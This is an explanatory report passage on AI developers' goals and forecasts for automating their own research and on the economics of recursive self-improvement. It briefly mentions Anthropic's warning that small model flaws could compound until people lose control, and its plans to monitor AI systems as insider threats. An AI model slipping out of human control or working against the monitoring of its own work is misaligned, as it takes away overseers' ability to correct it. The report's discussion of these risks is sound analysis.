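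The answer therefore depends largely on what "can" means. If it means that agents sometimes complete a well-specified three-day task with a person guiding them, OpenAI had very probably reached its target by September. Agents finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, so they would probably sometimes finish a longer one with help. If it means that a researcher can hand over a three-day task and expect it to be completed, the published evidence suggests that OpenAI had not reached its target, since agents working alone failed more than half the time even on tasks of two to four hours.

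In October 2025, Pachocki also promised interns that would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. The survey and the quieter support channel suggest that agents did speed up their work. OpenAI cautiously describes its findings as "consistent with the broader impression many of us have internally". No one compared similar teams with and without agents, so the size of the effect is unknown.

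### Marking its own work

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself. It also criticized the evidence for being mostly about spending and the definition for depending on its qualifiers.

The complaint about the definition is partly unfair. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern in March, six months before the announcement, as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI therefore did not invent the few-day standard in September to fit its results. The rest of the objection holds, because a company that defines a goal loosely and then measures its own success can hardly fail, and no outsider checked OpenAI's classifier or chose the tasks.

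OpenAI's staff came closest to replying. A new employee who discussed OpenAI's report on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, welcomed the transparency and asked readers which graphs were helpful, which were harmful and what else the company should measure. Others on the team said they hoped to make disclosure the norm and asked rival companies to publish similar data. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says the law should require labs to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

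This is a better defense against the charge of secrecy than against the charge that OpenAI graded its own work, but the openness has been useful. Naam, who thinks the results undercut the most dramatic forecasts, credits OpenAI with setting the standard for transparency. Critics could argue about interventions and success rates only because OpenAI had published them. The November follow-up also improved the reporting by including agents' success without help and separating the kinds of work they did well from those they did badly.

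OpenAI seems to have met the target in the modest sense it defined, though the multi-day part is unproven. The announcement is weak evidence about the 2028 goal, because an intern that does what researchers specify can be very useful while people still make nearly all the decisions, and a full automated researcher would have to make many of those decisions itself.

### Tests for March 2028

The 2028 system is supposed to complete larger research projects mostly on its own. An outside evaluator could test this on, say, thirty projects that each took OpenAI's staff at least a month and were finished after the system's training data ended. The system would get only the original aim and the same computing budget. Experts who didn't know which results came from people could then compare the two sets. The evaluator would have to set the pass mark beforehand and count unclear outcomes as failures.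 Someone would also need to record every human intervention and how long it took, because a system that needs forty hours of a researcher's help isn't working mostly on its own.

Whether such a system speeds up research is a separate question. OpenAI could test this by randomly assigning some teams to work without it for a few months, then comparing how much each group improved the company's models with the same number of chips. This would test the survey's hypothetical trade in practice. But it could disrupt research, and OpenAI would probably refuse to do it on a large scale while its rivals carried on as usual. A less disruptive version would give some teams the previous year's agents.

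Another approach is to trace each important change in OpenAI's next major model to its origin. Internal records could show whether a person or an agent proposed the change, designed the experiments and interpreted the results. OpenAI's interviews about the ideas behind its GPT-6 models were an informal version of this. A full count would help clarify the company's forecast that AI may be doing "a significant fraction" of its research by then.

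All these tests require access to a lab's private records. Labs can grant it, as Anthropic did for METR's November assessment, but The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. People without access can still check whether OpenAI publishes its test and pass mark before March 2028 or announces the result first, as it did with the intern.

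## What have the other AI developers said they are aiming for?

OpenAI is unusual in having given a date for a system it intends to build. The other developers have mostly published forecasts, descriptions of what their models already do, and warnings, all of which are easy to mistake for plans. A company with a goal is trying to bring something about and can fail, while a forecaster only expects something to happen and may not want it to. A report of current practice is a claim about the present, which an outsider with enough access could check. People who give a warning describe something that could go wrong, often without estimating how likely it is.

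The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) adds to the confusion. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies use it for any use of AI to help improve models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that RSI in the looser sense has been going on for years, because researchers use each generation of models to write code for the next. A company can therefore correctly say both that it is already doing RSI and that RSI is some way off.

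### Anthropic: Claude building the next Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a lot about automating its own research but has not set a target date for it. The closest thing to one is an estimate from its chief executive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January that a feedback loop within AI development was gaining momentum and "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next.

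That window runs from January 2027 to January 2028, so it ends before OpenAI's date of March 2028. It also concerns a more demanding system, since OpenAI's automated researcher would still work under human supervision. But Amodei was making a hedged forecast, so Anthropic won't have missed a target if people are still building Claude in January 2028.

Anthropic's longest statement on the subject is *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published in June 2026. It sets out the company's work in stages, from people typing code themselves to agents that hand hours of work to other agents. The final stage, "Closing the loop", is dated "20XX?" and has agents building and training models themselves. It describes full recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable" but says it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. This is much vaguer than what Amodei wrote five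 months earlier.

Much of the essay reports current practice. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Favaro and Clark say that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. Whether Anthropic's models could ever build their own successors depends on closing that gap.

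In April, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to research whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may someday have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves.

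That is a striking result, but the comparison was uneven. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, whereas two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80. The agents' computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so the extra time was cheap. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and a problem with a numerical score suits agents about as well as any research does. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

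Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. From real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

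The 64% score doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic chose moments when people went wrong. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A lab that let the model decide everything would face both kinds of moment without knowing which was which. The improvement between November and April is more informative than either score, although it covers only five months and relies on Claude as the judge.

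### Three futures, one of them favoured

Favaro and Clark then describe three ways things could go. In the first, progress stalls, because good research judgement doesn't come from adding more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. They don't think this is likely, since no capability they can measure has yet levelled off. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results. They think "we're likely heading into this scenario". In the third, which they call plausible, AI systems achieve full recursive self-improvement, and computing power largely determines how fast they improve.

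They give two arguments against a stall. First, big ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. So even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. Second, they suspect that "research taste" might be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The first argument is easier to accept because it requires no new capability. The second rests mostly on analogy, with some support from the next-step test.

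Anthropic's central forecast therefore looks a lot like OpenAI's goal for 2028. In both, AI systems do much of the research and people still decide what is worth doing. The main difference is that OpenAI presents this as something it will build, while Anthropic presents it as something that is happening.

Favaro and Clark also warn in the essay that small flaws in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models. Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, contrary to some popular opinion, and that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to understand RSI before they started hearing about it in earnest.

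In September, Anthropic tried to make its reports of current practice more regular. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how they divide their computing power. For the first measure, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development. ABC News explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising.

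Claude had written most of Anthropic's code (80%) by the spring but was leading only about a quarter of the research (26%) in September. The two figures measure different things several months apart, so the difference between them has no precise meaning, but they fit the general pattern that labs hand over coding long before they hand over the work as a whole.

Anthropic has not explicitly said that it intends to automate its research, but it came closest in its S-1, the prospectus it filed in October. Mowshowitz reads closing the loop, meaning automating AI research, as the core business plan in that document. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If his reading is right, automating research is a goal for Anthropic, though one without a date or a definition of success.

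### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a revised prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress set by its own safety policy. It made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic did not claim to have measured a doubling in its rate of progress, though press coverage could easily give that impression.

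*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. One of the two ways to meet the threshold is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time of the filing, doesn't seem close to this.

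The other way is for capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought otherwise. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such a contribution. Two further conditions apply:

- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
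- The trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic distinguishes in the policy between doubling the pace and doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling the pace is harder, since faster researchers may still have to wait just as long for chips.

The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes such a doubling or expects one. Counting expected doublings makes the policy stricter, because the company has to act sooner. By the time a new model scores above the old trend, the research behind it is months old and the next round may already be under way, so a company that waited for proof would take precautions only after progress had accelerated.

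In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened to it and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third version, it reported that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the disclosure first appeared in a paragraph of a share prospectus.

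Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks, is dated 9 November and reports that the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner seems right that the system card is about a single model while the other document, dated a day apart, is about where the company's research is heading, which would explain why the two appear to contradict each other.

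So the statement is a forecast, even though the verb is in the past tense. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about the speed-up so far, but Anthropic redacted material including the forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

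Meeting the threshold mostly leads to more monitoring. Anthropic plans to record critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

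### Fourteen days

By then, Amodei had begun to argue that the whole field should slow down. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation and some voluntary steps to bring this about.

As one of those steps, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei described this as a first small step towards a speed limit "to prevent full RSI". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the law Amodei proposes would require a 60- to 90-day wait, and that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

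The mathematician Olle Häggström was not impressed by the fourteen-day waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach extreme capabilities once RSI takes off. Waiting fourteen days for each would add up to 84 days, and Anthropic could presumably keep using the previous model during each wait. The waits would therefore slow development very little, although Amodei presents them as an experiment.

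Anthropic now says it wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, at least for the time being, yet in its prospectus it treats automating research as vital to its business. These aims are compatible if Anthropic wants AI to do most of the research with people in charge, the second of Favaro and Clark's three futures, and wants to stop short of the third, in which AI needs no people. Nobody at Anthropic has said exactly where the line between the two would fall.

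### Google DeepMind and AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models and one of the earliest concrete examples of a model improving its own training. A person gives the system a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Gemini proposes changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. The system stores the best versions in a database and draws examples from it for Gemini to improve on in the next round. After many rounds, the result may be a program that no engineer would have thought of.

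Google used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, to speed up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Gemini had therefore helped speed up its own training, but only slightly. The two numbers imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also needs a score that a computer can work out by itself. This suits questions such as "does this code give the same answer faster?" but not "is this line of research worth six months?" Google's account clearly describes what the company has done, but it shows the automation of one kind of task in the *build* phase and isn't evidence of a plan to automate the rest.

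Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more reserved than Altman or Amodei. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reported that he said Google was looking into whether models could keep learning "out in the wild" after training. Axios presented this as recursive self-improvement, but researchers usually call it continual learning, which is a different idea. A model could learn from its users for years without designing a successor, and an automated researcher could design an excellent one while its own abilities stayed fixed. So the remark is good evidence that Google wants models that keep learning, but not that it wants to automate its research.

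On a panel with Amodei at the same Davos meeting, Hassabis said the leading labs were all working on the self-improvement loop, but that it remained to be seen whether the loop could close without a human in it. He has long worked on systems that improve by themselves, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. A computer can check whether a chess move is legal and who won the game, but Hassabis told Axios that the real world is "way messier". That's a reason to expect the loop to close first where results are easy to score, as they were for AlphaEvolve.

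### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg was clearest about this in April 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta was building a coding agent and an AI research agent to advance its work on Llama, its family of models. He said Meta isn't mainly a business-software company and was building these tools primarily for itself. This goal is unusually good evidence that labs automate their own research first, because Meta had no plan to sell the tools. Zuckerberg also guessed that AI would be writing most of the code for these projects within 12 to 18 months, a forecast that covers code but not research as a whole.

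That July, he wrote in an open letter on "personal superintelligence" that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now. He gave no figures or examples, so the claim is hard to assess. It could describe a gain like AlphaEvolve's 1% or a much larger one.

In a December 2025 paper, two Meta researchers, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, argued for "co-improvement" instead of self-improving AI, which they thought was dangerous and further off than its enthusiasts supposed. Developers would train models specifically to do AI research with people, from coming up with ideas to running experiments, so that the people got better at it too. Labs would measure and reward how much people and models could discover together, rather than treating each step that no longer needed a person as progress. The paper is the two researchers' recommendation and doesn't commit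 Meta to anything.

Microsoft has mostly issued warnings. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, published an essay in favour of what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable systems that work on particular human problems within firm limits. He contrasted this with open-ended, highly autonomous systems, and asked how anyone could hope to contain AI designed to keep getting smarter than people. He did not reject using AI in AI research, but full recursive self-improvement would be hard to reconcile with his essay.

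In March 2026, Elon Musk said of the Grok models made by his company xAI that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" on model improvement, as ABC News reported. He was describing current practice, but he didn't say how much of the work people still did. His statement would be true whether their share had fallen from 99% to 95% or from 20% to 5%. Musk also sounds as if he approves, which Favaro and Clark did not when they described much the same trend.

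### MiniMax

Chinese companies make similar claims. MiniMax, a small developer, released a model called M2.7 in March 2026 and described it as the company's first model to take a deep part in its own development. The company said M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of its reinforcement-learning researchers' workflow. In one trial, the model went through more than 100 rounds of studying its failures, changing the code, testing the result and deciding whether to keep the change. MiniMax reported a 30% improvement on its internal tests.

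In that trial, M2.7 changed the software around the model, such as the instructions and tools an agent works with, but not the model itself. Such changes can be very useful, but they don't produce a more capable model. MiniMax also said it expected self-evolution to move gradually towards full autonomy, with AI coordinating everything from data to training and evaluation, but it didn't say when.

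MiniMax is tiny compared with OpenAI. If it can automate a third of a research team's workflow, then a company doesn't need a large budget to start automating its research, though it may still need one to get far.

### Companies founded to do this

Some investors are now funding companies whose business is automating AI research. Richard Socher, the chief executive of the search company You.com, told Axios in January 2026 that he had started one, which took the name Recursive Superintelligence, with people who had done the most exciting research in the area. "AI is code, and AI can code," Socher said. He argued that getting AI to improve itself properly could automate the scientific method. Bloomberg had reported that he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of around $4 billion.

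Ricursive Intelligence, despite its similar name, is a separate company with a narrower aim. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, worked on AI for chip design at Google. They want AI to design better chips, which would then train better AI. In January 2026 it raised $300 million, also at a valuation of about $4 billion.

These start-ups have stated the purest version of the goal. OpenAI and Anthropic have to divide their chips between research and customers, whereas a new company without customers can use all of its chips for research, though it has far fewer. OpenAI's planned spending on computing power for 2026 alone is more than ten times either start-up's valuation. The start-ups' funding is good evidence that serious investors think automated research would be valuable, but hardly any evidence about how soon it will arrive.

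### Who has given a date

Only OpenAI has publicly set itself a deadline for an automated researcher. Amodei has given a range of dates, but as a forecast about the technology, and Zuckerberg's timeline of 12 to 18 months applied only to code. Hassabis, Suleyman, Musk, Socher and MiniMax gave no dates in the remarks described here. Anthropic has given a date for its decision about the threshold, but not for the acceleration it expects.

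| Developer | Aim or claim | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher, working under human supervision | March 2028 | Goal |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | One generation of AI autonomously builds the next | Perhaps January 2027 to January 2028 | Forecast |
| Anthropic (Favaro and Clark) | AI does most of the development while people set direction; full RSI possible | None ("20XX?") | Report of practice, forecast and warning |
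| Anthropic (share prospectus) | Progress at twice the baseline pace, largely because of AI | None for the doubling itself | Forecast |
| Google DeepMind | AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training; models that keep learning after training | None | Report of practice; exploratory goal |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Agents for Meta's own model research | Most code written by AI by about October 2026 | Goal; the date is a forecast |
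| Microsoft (Suleyman) | Very capable AI within firm limits | None | Goal and warning |
| xAI (Musk) | People less and less involved in improving Grok | None | Report of practice |
| MiniMax | M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of a research workflow; full autonomy later | None | Report of practice and forecast |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Close the loop and automate the scientific method | None | Goal |

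## Why would automating research first help a company more than automating other work?

The main argument for automating research first is that it should lead to a better next model, which should in turn be better at research. If a frontier lab automated its accounts department instead, it would save those salaries every year, but its next model would be no better.

Selling automated accountancy to other companies would be a more serious alternative. The company could spend the revenue on chips to train better models, which would bring in more revenue, so this approach compounds too. It probably takes longer, because the company has to win customers, collect payment and wait for a data centre. Whether research should come first therefore depends on how much and how quickly automated research improves the models that do it.

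### Five premises

The compounding argument needs five premises:

1. The amount of research a lab can do limits how quickly its models improve.
2. AI can do that research, or enough of it to matter.
3. Better models do more research, or better research, so each improvement brings the next one sooner.
4. Rivals can't quickly copy what the leader gains.
5. A lead in capability turns into money or power, including money for more chips.

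Being first to speed up its research helps a company only if rivals are slow to copy it and it can use its lead while it lasts. If rivals were speeding up just as much, the company could improve faster and faster without gaining on them.

Automating research would automate the work of AI researchers, whom Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call the "scarcest and highest-value labor" in these companies in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Labs can hire another accountant fairly easily, but they offer top researchers pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, as Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional. Stix and colleagues expect automated research to create a winner-takes-all dynamic, in which the companies furthest ahead can most easily extend their lead.

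### What the labs have said about getting ahead

Anthropic made the argument most directly when it was selling shares. In a November 2026 video for investors, co-founder Tom Brown talked about "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a lab train the same model with less computing power. According to a transcript by software developer Willison (2026), a 4x multiplier would let Anthropic use 25 units of computing power to train a model that used to need 100, or use 100 units to train one that would have needed 400. Anthropic told investors that these discoveries build on each other and give it an advantage that is "hard to replicate". It also expects Claude to make these discoveries by itself, faster and faster, as RSI approaches.

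The multipliers compound quickly. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei put the common ones at about 1.2x, with an occasional 2x and a very rare 10x. Eight 1.2x gains together come to about 4.3x. But he also wrote that every frontier lab regularly finds such multipliers. If so, they help every lab, and Anthropic gets ahead only if it finds more of them or keeps them to itself for longer.

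Anthropic made a bolder claim in a 2023 pitch deck for investors, which said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". TechCrunch obtained the deck that April, and the quotation appears in a repost of its story, *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*. Slashdot's partial repost, *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, said that Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion of that on a model ten times as capable as the best of the day.

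The quoted passage doesn't mention automated research, though people often cite that line as evidence that Anthropic was planning for RSI. The sentence before it says the models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, so the expected lead might have come from revenue. It also isn't clear who "anyone" is, but the deck's plural "companies" suggests a small group that newcomers can't join more than it suggests a single winner. The deck was also meant to raise money, which gave Anthropic a reason to tell investors that they would lose their chance if they waited.

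Amodei's 2025 essay explains how one country could gain a lasting lead in AI over another. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he wrote, there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He thought the United States and its allies might get such a temporary lead over China, but only if China couldn't obtain millions of advanced chips. In the same essay he expected several American companies to have all the chips they needed, so his argument gives no reason to think that one of them would gain a lasting lead over the others.

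Pachocki has made a more defensive case for OpenAI, saying that RSI is "the only way to remain at the frontier." He compares pursuing it with OpenAI's decision around 2017 to seek far more chips than it had originally planned to use. The company had seen more computing power improve results in one project after another, and it believed there was no other way to be at the frontier. He thinks of automated research as a more dramatic form of the same thing, a new way of turning computing power into intelligence.

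*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next. The scenario measures the speed-up as the number of months of ordinary progress that the company makes in one month with AI's help, and this number rises with each generation of models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) lists *AI 2027* among the influential essays that expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, in its case by 2027. The scenario shows how the premises fit together, but it can't confirm them because it depends on Kokotajlo and colleagues' estimates.

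### Two companies, three months apart

To see what a lead is worth, suppose a number *L* measures how capable a company's best model is, and *L* rises by 1 + 0.05*L* each month. The 1 is what people achieve without AI, and the 0.05*L* is what the models add, so a better model adds more. If two companies are identical except that one started three months earlier, the leader is at 3.2 when the follower starts at 0.

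After 24 months the leader is at 57.1 units and the follower at 46.4. The gap has grown from 3.2 units to 10.7, as expected if progress compounds. But the leader is still only three months ahead, because the follower is on the same path and will reach 57.1 three months after the leader did. The gap is larger because both companies now make more progress in three months than they used to.

Suppose the follower also copies a share *k* of the gap each month, perhaps by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff or studying its products. The gap then grows at a rate of 0.05 − *k*. If the follower copies 5% a month, copying cancels compounding and the gap stays at 3.2 units, which is less than one month's progress by month 24. If it copies 10% a month, the gap shrinks to about one unit by then.

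The table shows where the two companies stand after 24 months under different assumptions.

| What happens | Leader | Follower | Gap | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both automate and nobody copies | 57.1 | 46.4 | 10.7 | 3 months |
| The follower copies 5% of the gap each month | 57.1 | 53.9 | 3.2 | 0.9 months |
| The follower automates a year late | 57.1 | 38.3 | 18.8 | 5.6 months |
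| The follower never automates | 57.1 | 24 | 33.1 | 11.2 months |
| The lead pays for more chips, which raise the leader's 0.05 to 0.06 | 67.3 | 46.4 | 20.9 | 4.8 months |

Being first matters most if rivals automate late, if copying is slow, or if the leader can use its advantage to get more computing power. If none of these is true, the leader keeps only the three-month lead it already had.

The numbers in this example are invented, including the 0.05, but it helps explain Pachocki's position. In it, a company that refuses to automate falls from three months behind to eleven, while one that automates along with everyone else roughly holds its place. So a lab can have a strong reason to automate its research even if it doesn't expect to get further ahead of its competitors.

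### Would more research labour speed things up?

Better algorithms have clearly made a great difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5x a year. It's less clear that ten times as many researchers would have found improvements close to ten times as fast.

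Ball starts from Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain each year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, having ten times as many would raise the yearly gain to forty times. He thinks this is unlikely, since people may already have found most of the improvements that were practical to use. Automated researchers might then only double the yearly gain to eight times, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8 times. In his most pessimistic case, there is nothing extra to find, and labs just get the same gains sooner. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the wide range from 4.8 to 40 reflects how little anyone knows about the likely effect.

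Pachocki gives a reason to favor the lower end. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries people make while scaling up, and says important algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power. If the ideas come from having more chips, extra researchers will help less than extra chips. But the correlation could have another cause, since the labs that can afford the most chips can also afford the best people.

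Work that AI can't yet do may also hold up all the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. In this model, better technology gives a lab more AI labour from the same chips and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

By Leike's arithmetic, a lab whose people still do a tenth of the work can get at most ten times as much research done, however cheap the AI becomes. A lab that wants its progress to compound therefore needs models that can take over the remaining tasks, such as choosing what to investigate, and not just more copies of a model that codes well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent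 an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

### When ideas get harder to find

Even if AI can do the research, the gap in Good's argument remains, because improvements may get harder to find.

Economists often study this with Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues adapt to AI. Let *A* be a lab's algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when the lab needs less computing power to train a model of a given quality. New discoveries raise *A*. A high *A* may help researchers make further discoveries, but it may also mean they have already found the easy ones.

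Progress accelerates without extra people or chips only if a 1% higher *A* makes discoveries come more than 1% faster. If they come less than 1% faster, each year's discoveries add a smaller percentage to the total. The speedup is well below 1% in industries from farming to semiconductors, so they need more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, work by Erdil and others (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025) suggests that the speedup in research on software and AI algorithms is also too small for progress to accelerate, unless another feedback loop adds to it.

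AI provides such a loop. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and capable models help find more efficient algorithms. The condition for what Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration" becomes

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect from the Jones model, *b* is the effect of more capable models on discoveries, and *c* is the effect of more efficient algorithms on capability. Each is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If models become more useful to researchers and *b* rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. A fairly small change in how much the models help can therefore determine whether growth slows or speeds up, which is one reason experts disagree so much about the outcome.

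The same condition can be expressed as a single number, *r*, the return to research. If the research workforce grows by 10% a year, efficiency eventually grows by *r* times 10%. Suppose AI can replace human researchers, and higher efficiency lets a lab run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 1.2, 10% growth in the workforce leads to 12% growth in efficiency, then 12% growth in the number of AI researchers, then 14.4% growth in efficiency. If *r* is 0.8, growth slows from 10% to 8% to 6.4%, and keeps slowing toward zero.

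*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Those values would be high enough, but the estimates come from limited data and simplified models, and 1.2 leaves little room for error.

Cunningham and colleagues looked at how much the models were helping in practice and got a less dramatic answer. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. Ten more points would multiply productivity by about 2.4 at that rate, compared with about 4 at 15%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the return has been rising lately, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold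 soon.

The two results are compatible because the estimates of *r* apply to a case where AI could fully replace researchers, while the 9% applies to models that still need a lot of human help. The results are also less independent than they look, because Whitfill worked on both. A handful of people have produced much of the evidence on the economics of RSI.

The threshold also determines whether a company's lead grows or shrinks. If two labs have the same staff and chips but one has better algorithms, that lab improves by a larger percentage each month above the threshold and pulls away. Below the threshold, it improves by a smaller percentage than the other lab, because it has used up more of the easy ideas and its better models don't fully compensate. The follower would then slowly catch up without copying anything. The earlier example of the two companies assumed they were above the threshold,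 at least if every unit of *L* stands for the same percentage improvement. Real labs had not reached the threshold by September 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

Even above the threshold, acceleration could stop after a while as other shortages appear. A lab might not mind, because a year or two of faster progress could be worth a great deal to the company that got it first.

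### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

An AI researcher with a new idea still has to test it, and tests need chips. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, responded to Anthropic's June essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI) by saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stood in the way. If he is right, a lab could add 100,000 automated researchers, but most of their experiments would have to wait for computers.

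More or better thinking might reduce the need for experiments. A good researcher can rule out bad ideas in advance, or design a small test that is as informative as a large one. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how much thinking can replace experiments at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, by looking at how the labs responded as wages rose and computing got cheaper between 2014 and 2024. If labs can easily use chips in place of people, they should have bought many more chips per employee, but if they need the two in fixed proportions, that ratio should have changed little.

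The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. Above 1, they can largely do so, and below 1, a shortage of either holds back the other. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of computing, labs would use about six times as much computing power per employee. An elasticity this high would suggest that automated researchers could make progress without more chips.

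Their second estimate accounted for the growing size of frontier models. An improvement that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to run tests at close to full scale, and those tests cost more every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

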